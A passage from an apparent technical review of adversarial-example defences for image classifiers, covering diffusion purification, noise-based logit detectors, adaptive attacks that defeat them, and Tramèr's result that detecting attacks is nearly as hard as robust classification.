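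Nie and colleagues tested an attacker with full knowledge. Computing a gradient through hundreds of denoising steps normally requires storing every step, which takes too much memory. They used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps while working backwards, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors in this reconstruction stay small.

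### Tests of diffusion purification since 2023

Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that these errors mattered. They computed gradients directly where memory allowed, and elsewhere used a denoising process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They ran projected gradient descent for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. ADP and GDMP are other purification methods based on diffusion or closely related models, and DISCO rebuilds images with a different kind of network.

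| Defence | Earlier method of testing | Lee and Kim's test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

DiffPure's measured accuracy depended on the attack as well as the gradient. With the better gradients, its accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under projected gradient descent. AutoAttack was the standard test for adversarially trained networks, whose output for a given input is always the same, but it is less suited to a defence that uses randomness. DiffPure kept 79.5% accuracy against L2 changes of up to 0.5, so it is robust to some attacks.

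Lee and Kim proposed purifying an image several times with gradually changing amounts of noise, and reported that this improved robustness under their own test. Other researchers tried to guide the denoising. According to *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), GDMP uses the input image as a guide, while MimicDiffusion tries to follow the path the model would have taken from a clean image. The paper notes that guided methods still lacked a basic evaluation. GDMP's result of 24.1% suggests caution, because a guide taken from the attacked image may also bring back part of the attack.

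According to *DiffAttack* (2023), earlier general-purpose attacks failed against diffusion purification defences because of vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. The paper introduces an attack that deals with all three problems and succeeds against these defences.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, also objected that the usual tests purify each attacked image only once. Purification is random, and an attacker can often submit the same image again. A system that labels an image correctly 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row. They reported that the defence collapsed once they corrected the gradients and allowed for repeated attempts. A majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness, but they found an attack that defeated this too.

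### Comparison with adversarial training

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 0.031. Lee and Kim measured almost the same accuracy for DiffPure, 46.8%, at almost the same limit. The attacks were different and Lee and Kim used only 512 images, so a gap of a few points would mean little. Still, DiffPure, a 2022 defence that had appeared to beat the best adversarially trained networks, did no better than a defence from 2017.

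Adversarial training has improved since then. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. AutoAttack is a more reliable test for an adversarially trained network than for DiffPure. On this evidence, adversarial training is clearly ahead on CIFAR-10 against the kind of attack it trains for.

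Purification still has the advantage of working with an existing classifier, without having to choose one kind of attack in advance. However, it must run a large generative model on every input, and it can reduce the accuracy of the classifier it protects. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model that they group with purification. It had 49.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 53.7% for its underlying classifier alone.

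### Detecting attacks with diffusion scores

A diffusion model can also help detect an attack without rebuilding the image. To remove noise, it estimates the score $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. For a standard normal distribution, the score at $x$ is $-x$, so it points back towards the bulk of the data and its size grows with distance, from −0.5 at 0.5 to −4 at 4.

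The score of an image depends on the noise level $t$, and a detector that uses a single level may miss an attack that another would reveal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, averaged over many levels:

$$\mathrm{EPS}(x) = \mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\big]$$

Their detector uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare this average with the averages of a set of natural images. Unlike the batch tests, it can test a single image. It also doesn't need access to the classifier.

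However, Zhou and colleagues warn that an earlier detector of this type is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use diffusion models. A diffusion score may still be useful against attackers who do not know about it, or who lack the extra computing power that an adaptive attack needs.

### Reconstruction error and AI-generated images

MagNet treats a high reconstruction error as suspicious, but some detectors of AI-generated images treat a low one as suspicious. Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, first produce a compressed code and then turn it into a picture with the decoder half of an autoencoder. That autoencoder usually reproduces the generator's own pictures more accurately than real photographs. The defender does not have to train anything, and can cover several generators by taking the lowest error across their autoencoders.

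*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, August 2026) tested three such detectors, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD, on 100 real photographs and 300 pictures from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The attacker slightly altered the generated pictures to make them harder to reconstruct. With changes of 3/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, the AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below.

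The attacks did not target a particular detector, and they often worked even when the detector used a different autoencoder from the attacker's. JPEG compression or blurring sometimes weakened the attacks slightly but did not restore reliable detection. The attacker also has an unusual advantage, because anyone who generates images with an open model already has its autoencoder.

Unlike the rest of RDD, one optional part became better at identifying the altered pictures as the changes grew. This part measures how well the diffusion model itself can reconstruct the image's code. Including it weakened the attack, especially the version aimed at the code, but the test covered only 100 generated pictures and did not include an attack designed to fool this part as well. Demchenko and colleagues note that their samples were small and that attacks may work less well for commercial generators whose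 autoencoders are secret.

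## Measuring how class scores move under random noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses random noise only to test an image, whereas DiffPure uses it to hide an attack. The detector makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies them all and records how the logits change. Like the dropout score of Feinman and colleagues, it measures how stable a prediction is, but it randomises the image instead of the network.

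Roth and colleagues looked at the direction in which the logits moved when they added noise to an image. They did not simply accept the classifier's answer for the noisy copy, because plain noise usually reduces accuracy too much for the number of attacks it corrects. They used the direction because, when they added noise to an adversarial image, the true class gained probability faster than the other classes, even though it did not overtake the wrong one.

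### The statistic

Let $z_c(x)$ be the logit of class $c$ for an image $x$, and let $y$ be the class predicted for $x$. The gap $z_c(x) - z_y(x)$ is negative for every other class. The detector adds random noise $\eta$ and averages the change in each gap:

$$g_c(x) = \mathbb E_\eta\Big[\big(z_c(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\big) - \big(z_c(x) - z_y(x)\big)\Big]$$

A positive value means that class $c$ is catching up with the predicted class. Some classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector compares each change with what is normal for that pair of classes. If $\mu_{y,c}$ and $\sigma_{y,c}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the change for clean images of class $y$, the standardised score is

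$$\bar g_c(x) = \frac{g_c(x) - \mu_{y,c}}{\sigma_{y,c}}$$

The detector flags the image if $\bar g_c(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau_{y,c}$ for any class $c$ other than $y$.

Suppose a classifier's logits for a picture are 6 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for horse. Averaged over many noisy copies of the picture, the logits are 5.2, 4.9 and 1.0.

| | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to cat without noise | −1.0 | −5.0 |
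| Average gap with noise | −0.3 | −4.2 |
| Change | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Mean change for clean cats | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Standard deviation for clean cats | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Standardised change | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The horse gap changes more, but a change of that size is common in clean pictures of cats. The dog gap exceeds its threshold, so the detector flags the picture.

The simplest way to guess the true class from the same scores is to pick the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most, which is dog in this example. Cat still has the highest average logit under noise, so classifying the noisy copies would have given the wrong answer. Roth and colleagues got better results by passing all the standardised changes to a logistic regression trained on adversarial images.

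### The adversarial cone

Their explanation is that an attack finds a very specific direction in which the classifier fails, and noise moves the image away from that direction. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the distance from an adversarial image to its original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. The scores are therefore most likely to move back toward the original's class.

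Roth and colleagues mapped the region around an adversarial image by averaging the probability of the true class over many planes, each containing the attack direction and one random direction. The wrong class occupied a narrow cone, which they call an adversarial cone, with the true class on both sides.

They also checked whether adversarial images were unstable because they lay closer to a class boundary. The adversarial images were slightly further away, with an average L2 distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37, compared with 0.27 for natural images.

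The cone finding applies to particular attacks. Roth and colleagues conjectured that common attacks produce changes that are not robust to noise. They gave conditions under which the test would work, but did not show that every adversarial image has this weakness.

### The original results

The static attack was projected gradient descent. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 2/255, the detector caught 99.6% to 99.9% of attacked images for five networks, at false positive rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255. False positive rates are in brackets, and accuracy is for attacked images after correction.

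| Network | Static: detected | Static: accuracy | Adaptive: detected | Adaptive: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 99.1% (0.2%) | 92.7% | 71.4% (4.5%) | 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 95.0% (0.8%) | 89.5% | 75.5% (2.8%) | 56.6% |
| 4-layer network | 93.8% (1.4%) | 67.6% | 81.3% (4.1%) | 56.5% |

The detector also caught 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner images on the 7-layer network, with a false positive rate of 4.8%, although the logistic regression had not been trained on that attack.

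For the adaptive test, Roth and colleagues looked for images that fooled the classifier on average across 100 noisy copies. More than a quarter of these images passed the detector on the wide network, although Roth and colleagues write in their introduction that even an attacker who knows about the defence cannot evade it. The corrected accuracy was 56.0%, close to the 55.2% that an adversarially trained version of the network achieved under a standard attack. The detector reduced accuracy on clean images less than adversarial training did, leaving it at 91.7% compared with 87.3%.

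Roth and colleagues compared their 71.4% detection rate with 2% for dropout. The comparison is uneven because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack specifically to defeat dropout, while Roth and colleagues used its main idea against their own detector, which measures something else.

### Stability and confidence

Tramèr and colleagues found the mismatch by splitting the statistic in two. Let $L_c(x) = z_y(x) - z_c(x)$ be the predicted class's lead over class $c$. The average change in the gap is then

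$$g_c(x) = L_c(x) - \mathbb E_\eta\big[L_c(x+\eta)\big]$$

An image looks suspicious if its predicted class loses an unusual amount of its lead under noise. This can happen because the lead is very small with noise or very large without it. The table gives invented figures for the predicted class's lead over the true class or, for the clean photograph, over the runner-up.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Loss |
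|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack that stops just past the boundary | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Attack that maximises confidence | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Attack that maximises confidence across noisy copies | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Attack that aims for an ordinary lead | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The adaptive test by Roth and colleagues corresponds to the fourth row. It made the images more resistant to noise, but the classifier's confidence in them was abnormally high, which the detector could still pick up.

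Tramèr and colleagues instead tried to give each adversarial image logits like those of a real image from another class. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, with the same distortion limit, the detector caught 17% of these images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. More sources did not help because keeping the false positive rate fixed required adjusting the detector's thresholds. When the attack also took the noise into account, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate. The classifier was wrong on every image.

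### Imitating normal logits

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently reached nearly the same result with a similar attack. They also tried to improve the detector by giving a small neural network the logits of the image and the average logits of its noisy copies. This network can learn any pattern the original test uses, as well as others. The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, for noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the pixel range.

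| Detector | Ordinary attack | Attack averaged over noise | Attack that imitates normal logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Neural network | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

The neural network detected the attack averaged over noise much better than the test did, which means the attack still left unusual logits. Neither detector worked against images with normal logits, and both flagged these images less often than they flagged clean photographs. Noise no longer moved these images back towards the true class, and the cone had disappeared.

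Hosseini and colleagues then trained the neural network on the imitations. Its detection rate rose to 62.7%, but fell to 1.7% when the attacker targeted the new version. After 25 rounds of retraining against new attacks, the final detector caught 2.9%. Metzen and colleagues had reported better results from similar training, but only against their own attack.

Hosseini and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier can be accurate even if its wrong answers are stable, so an adversarial image need not have unstable logits. They conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments support this for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but do not prove it for every classifier. Tramèr and colleagues point out that imitating another class's logits is hard on an adversarially trained network, and they leave open how well the noise test would work on such a network.

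### Two tests that pull in opposite directions

An attacker can make an image more stable by pushing it deeper into the wrong class. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to block this by adding a test that rejects images too far from a class boundary. Their detector makes two kinds of measurement:

- **Stability.** It adds Gaussian noise and computes the L1 gap between the class probabilities before and after. A large gap is suspicious.
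- **Closeness to a boundary.** It attacks the image itself and counts the steps needed to change the predicted class, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class. A large number of steps is suspicious.

A natural image can pass both tests even when it is near a boundary, because in many dimensions random noise hardly moves an image in any particular direction. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a total length of about 39, but its movement towards a given flat boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the boundary is at a distance of 1, noise practically never moves the image across it, but a deliberate change of length 1 does.

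Yu and colleagues expected adversarial images to fail one test or the other. An image just inside the wrong class would be unstable, and one far enough inside to be stable would take too many steps to move out of that class. They tested this with an adaptive attack that tried to satisfy every test at once. The table shows detection rates on ImageNet for three step sizes of the attack. Each row has its own thresholds, set for a 20% false positive rate.

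| Test | Small steps | Medium steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Steps to a chosen class | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| Steps to any other class | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All combined | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

The more often the attack evaded the stability test, the less often it evaded the test towards a chosen class. Together, the two tests caught at least 49% of its images, while feature squeezing caught almost none of the images from an attack adapted to it. On CIFAR-10, the lowest rate was 37%. Yu and colleagues did not recommend the detector for that dataset, because its images are further from class boundaries and the network tolerated only a tenth as much noise.

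Even with these figures, the detector would be hard to use. If 1 in 1,000 inputs were adversarial, only about 1 in 400 alarms would be correct. Checking a normal image also took about five seconds.

### Whether the tension held

The tension did not protect the classifier when Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated it. They suspected that the original attack had too many goals at once, so they instead looked for adversarial images at an intermediate depth, far enough inside the wrong class to be stable but close enough to the boundary to pass the other test. Such images usually existed. The new attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images on either dataset.

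An adversarial image has to be far enough from the boundary to pass the stability test but near enough to pass the closeness test, and the range of suitable depths was sometimes extremely narrow. But the thresholds have to let natural images through, so some combination of stability and closeness must pass. In the flat-boundary example, an adversarial image at a distance of 1 on the wrong side is exactly as stable and as close to the boundary as a natural image at a distance of 1 on the right side. For the defence to work, the shape of the wrong-class regions had to rule out this combination, and it usually did not.

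Tramèr and colleagues also found a flaw in how the detector counted steps. Standard projected gradient descent takes steps of a fixed size, but the detector's version took steps in proportion to the gradient, which can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is very confident. The count therefore depended on confidence as well as distance. This may explain why clean CIFAR-10 images needed so many steps to reach any other class, which is why this part of the detector caught nothing. They thought standard steps would probably have made the detector more effective, but left open how much more robust it would be.

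### Noise tests in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial images can also be more stable under noise than clean ones. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with short text descriptions, and measured how far noise moved an image's features relative to the size of those features. Adversarial images moved less than clean ones under noise of up to 4/255, and became unusually sensitive only under stronger noise. This measure records total movement, whereas Roth and colleagues measured only movement towards another class. Even so, a detector that flagged unstable images would have flagged clean images instead of adversarial ones at low noise levels.

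Xing and colleagues used this "false stability" to decide which images to repair. If an image's features move too little under noise, their system alters the image to push its features away from where they started. This raised CLIP's average accuracy across 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% under attacks of up to 1/255, but lowered it from 61.5% to 59.8% on clean images. The attacker in these tests had CLIP's weights but did not know about the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025) found that the stability check separated clean and adversarial images poorly, especially when the categories were very similar, and proposed comparing the responses to weak and strong noise instead.

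*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* applies a noise test to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Each classifier labels an image as healthy or diseased. The detector adds noise to the image eight times, takes the median change in the prediction and flags the image if that change exceeds two standard deviations. It caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images at a 3.0% false positive rate.

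All these attacks were static and stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, so they tended to leave images just past the boundary, where a noise test works best. The averages also exclude attacks that failed to fool the classifier. In a separate test on X-rays that included failed attacks, the detection rate was 86.1%.

The paper argues that attacks that withstand noise are hard to create, and in its conclusion it presents the "inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength of the method. It reports no attempt to craft such an attack, and does not cite Roth, Hosseini or the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues.

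## Whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying correctly under attack

Researchers broke these detectors one at a time, which left open whether a better detector would work. Tramèr (2021) gave a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that anyone with a reliable detector and unlimited computing time could build a classifier that labels attacked images correctly, as long as the distortion is at most half of what the detector can handle. Since nobody knows how to build a highly robust classifier, claims of very high detection rates need strong evidence.

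### Why refusing looks easier

A classifier under attack has to assign the right label to an altered image, while a detector only has to flag the image as suspect so that the system can decline to classify it. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, where abstaining is often much safer than acting on a wrong answer.

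To compare the two tasks, Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system that returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for a clean image $x$ if it meets two conditions:

- It gives $x$ itself the correct label.
- It rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so it is robust only if it labels every image within $\epsilon$ of the clean image correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of clean images for which a system is robust.

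### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a system with a detector has a robust accuracy of 80% at distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr's construction turns it into a classifier that never refuses and has a robust accuracy of at least 80% at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on $\hat x$. If it returns a label, output that label.
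2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean image $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat x$. If the system accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the system rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds an image the system accepts, because $x$ is one and lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$.

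The search might find a different accepted image $x'$ before it reaches $x$. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of the clean image. The system labels every image it accepts in that range correctly, so the classifier gives the right answer whichever accepted image it finds.

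Suppose images are points on a line and a clean picture of a cat is at 0. The system answers "cat" between −1 and 1, answers "dog" above 4 and rejects everything else, so it is robust at distance 4 for this picture. If an attacker moves the picture to 2, the system rejects it. The classifier searches within distance 2 of that point, from 0 to 4, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and answers "cat". If the attacker moves the picture to 3.2, the search covers 1.2 to 5.2 and finds only points labelled "dog". The classifier's guarantee therefore covers only a distance of 2, half that of the original system.

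Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse construction turns a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ into a system robust with detection at distance $\epsilon$. The system rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it.

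Suppose a classifier labels points below 2.1 "cat" and points above 2.1 "dog", so it is robust at distance 2 for a cat picture at 0. The new system rejects everything within 2 of the boundary, from 0.1 to 4.1. It still accepts the clean picture at 0, and an attacker has to move that picture by more than 4 to get the label "dog".

In general, if the system accepts a wrong label for an image within $\epsilon$ of the original, the classifier must also give that wrong label to the point halfway between the two. That point is within $\epsilon/2$ of the original, so the classifier was not robust at that distance. Tramèr states the result for any measure of distance, but this step needs a halfway point, which always exists under the L2 and L-infinity norms but may not under L0, since nothing lies halfway between two images that differ in one pixel.

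Unlike the main result, the converse also lowers accuracy on clean images to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the new system rejects every clean image near a class boundary.

Because of the factor of two, refusing to answer can still help. According to Tramèr, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 is about 79% without extra training data. With unlimited computing time, the converse turns that classifier into one that can refuse to answer and has at least 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier at 8/255 in 2023 had 66.6%, according to *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023).

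### Possible in principle, too slow in practice

To classify a CIFAR-10 image, the classifier built from a detector at 8/255 has to search all images within 4/255 of it. Each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images. A gradient-based search would be enough if it reliably found an accepted image, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, robust detector where every robust classifier is too slow to use. Tramèr thinks detectors are unlikely to have this advantage with current methods, because data seem to limit robustness more than computing does. He cites a proof by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more training examples however much computing is available. Adversarially trained networks can also reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so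 their difficulty is generalising to new ones. The theorem's construction needs no data beyond what the detector's designers used.

This evidence is indirect. Other researchers have constructed tasks where learning a robust classifier is possible in principle but computationally hard, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Tramèr acknowledges that his theorem does not make detection hard on those tasks. He considers them unnatural and points out that people recognise slightly altered photographs, so some efficient process for classifying natural images robustly must exist.

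### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of fourteen published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated a lower limit on robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had a 20% false positive rate, missed up to 19% of attacks and used a classifier with a 5% error rate. These figures give a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. The best known classifier at a distance of 2 had a robust accuracy of 10%.

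The table shows the eight detectors in Tramèr's survey that earlier sections describe.

| Detector | Dataset | Distortion limit | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
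| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity, 26/255 | At least 7% | 5% |

(Hendrycks and Gimpel used the smaller Tiny-ImageNet, so their row is only a rough comparison.)

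For twelve of the fourteen detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than any known one, though none of the papers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art. That fits most of the twelve, but the margin is only seven points for Feinman's detector and two for Yu's.

Most of the designers had tested only static attacks, but Tramèr's calculation treats the resulting detection rates as if they held against every attack. The table therefore shows how implausible those rates would be for an attacker who adapts, but it does not prove that anyone misreported a result.

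A reader can apply the same check to a new detector. If its designers report 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the result is as surprising as a classifier with 90% at 4/255, where the best classifier had about 79% when Tramèr wrote. The designers may have tested against attacks that were too weak, or made a major advance in classification without noticing. Detection may also have a computational advantage over classification, which would itself be a discovery.

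A robustness claim can also be implausible because its distortion limit is so large. One MNIST detector reportedly withstood adaptive attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much distortion could usually replace the image with a genuine picture of another digit.

Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. The noise test by Roth and colleagues passed, with 66% against 79%, but in 2020 a redesigned attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

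Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With the limits doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. Because these figures are proven, weak attacks cannot explain them, so they support the view that with current methods, detection about doubles the distance a defence can withstand and does little more.

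### The price of a refusal

Tramèr's definition lets a system reject any altered image without penalty, even if the change is tiny. Chen and colleagues object that rejections can cause problems, since a car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to step in. They examined a detector with 75.5% robust accuracy on MNIST at an L-infinity limit of 0.4. It rejected only 1.8% of clean digits, but for 99.3% of test digits, some change of 0.02 or less made it reject the image.

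They therefore require correct labels for changes up to $\alpha\epsilon$ and allow rejection only beyond that. For two classes, they prove that a system that rejects everything within $\delta\epsilon$ of a classifier's boundary has an error no higher than the classifier's robust error at distance

$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\,\epsilon,\; (1 - \delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and $\delta = 1/2$, this is Tramèr's converse, and $\epsilon'$ is $\epsilon/2$. If the system has to label changes up to half the limit correctly ($\alpha = 1/2$), the best choice of $\delta$ is 1/4 and $\epsilon'$ rises to $0.75\epsilon$. At $\alpha = 1$, $\epsilon'$ equals $\epsilon$, and rejecting images no longer helps. Chen and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, so no rejection rule can always do better.

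### Where the equivalence stops

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. An adversarial patch is a visible sticker that covers part of an image. The usual measure of patches does not obey the inequality, so the theorem does not cover them. Chen and colleagues also mention an attack restricted to a random subspace of the features, against which classifiers that can abstain provably do better than those that cannot.

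A defender can also gain by seeing the unlabelled test images before settling on a classifier. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes a method that uses them, called Rejectron. It looks for other classifiers that agree with the chosen one on all the training data but disagree with it on many test images, and then rejects the disputed images. It has guarantees even if the attacker replaces the test images entirely, but Palumbo and colleagues report that it did poorly with deep networks under strong attacks.

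Palumbo and colleagues combined seeing the test images with Tramèr's rule of rejecting images near a boundary. In theory, the combination tolerates three times as much distortion as seeing the test images without the option to reject. This guarantee holds only if the method finds a suitable classifier, which it may not. A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting rejections of altered images as successes. Palumbo and colleagues compare this with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier. Under Tramèr's rule, the comparison would instead be with the 79% at 4/255, so the result is plausible but not a breakthrough.

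For some tasks, detection can even be the harder problem. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared detecting bad inputs with mitigating them, which means answering correctly anyway. They proved that the two are equivalent for classification under their definitions. They also constructed a generative task, where an input can have many correct answers, and proved under cryptographic assumptions that a defender can protect it by mitigation but not by detection.

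In a later version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) explain that Tramèr's reduction does not apply to their setting, because their attacker can submit any input and both sides have limited computing power. They also show that disagreement between two classifiers is a warning sign because at least one label must be wrong, whereas two different answers to a generative task can both be right.

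### Errors among perfectly normal data

Tramèr's theorem holds wherever adversarial examples lie, but a density-based detector works only if they fall where normal data are rare. Grosse and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than normal data, and PixelDefend and Defense-GAN relied on a similar assumption.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the assumption on artificial data whose distribution they knew exactly. The task was to tell which of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point came from. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors while staying on the sphere, so every point they tried was a valid example of its class. They found errors at an average distance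 of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so these adversarial points have the same density as the points they started from. Neither a perfect density model nor a typicality test could detect them.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors must be close by whenever they are not extremely rare. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of

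$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. Even if all the errors form a compact cap around one pole, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and so comes close to most other points.

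They concluded that on this dataset, an adversarial example has no feature that shows it was tampered with. They were more cautious about real images. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59, while an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore does not force errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the result as a warning about geometry, and probably not a full explanation of adversarial images.

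### Attacks that leave the manifold and attacks that stay on it

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found evidence for both sides. They generated pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with known shifts, rotations and changes of scale, so they knew the manifold exactly. When they attacked a classifier with projected gradient descent, the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image was almost always the original picture, which means the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. They found the same pattern on handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from neighbouring images.

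Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain why moving an image off the manifold of natural images is the easy way to attack a classifier. If natural images vary in only a few ways, most directions in pixel space lead off the manifold. A classifier can be accurate on the manifold but wrong just beside it.

These results support density-based detection of ordinary attacks, at least on simple images. The density model must still be accurate enough to detect such small changes.

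Stutz and colleagues also attacked the classifier without leaving the manifold. They changed the settings that generate a picture, such as a letter's rotation or the code of a generative model trained on one class, rather than its pixels. The changes made visual sense, such as an 8 losing its tail. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but they existed on every dataset they tested. Training the classifier on more images made them rarer, in step with its falling test error on unmodified images, but did not make ordinary adversarial examples rarer.

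Adversarial examples on the manifold are thus ordinary mistakes that an attacker has searched for. A density threshold that rejected them would also reject similar clean images, so the remedy is a more accurate classifier. The evidence is weaker for real images, because the generative models only approximate the manifold and some of the images they produced looked unrealistic.

### Patterns that people cannot see

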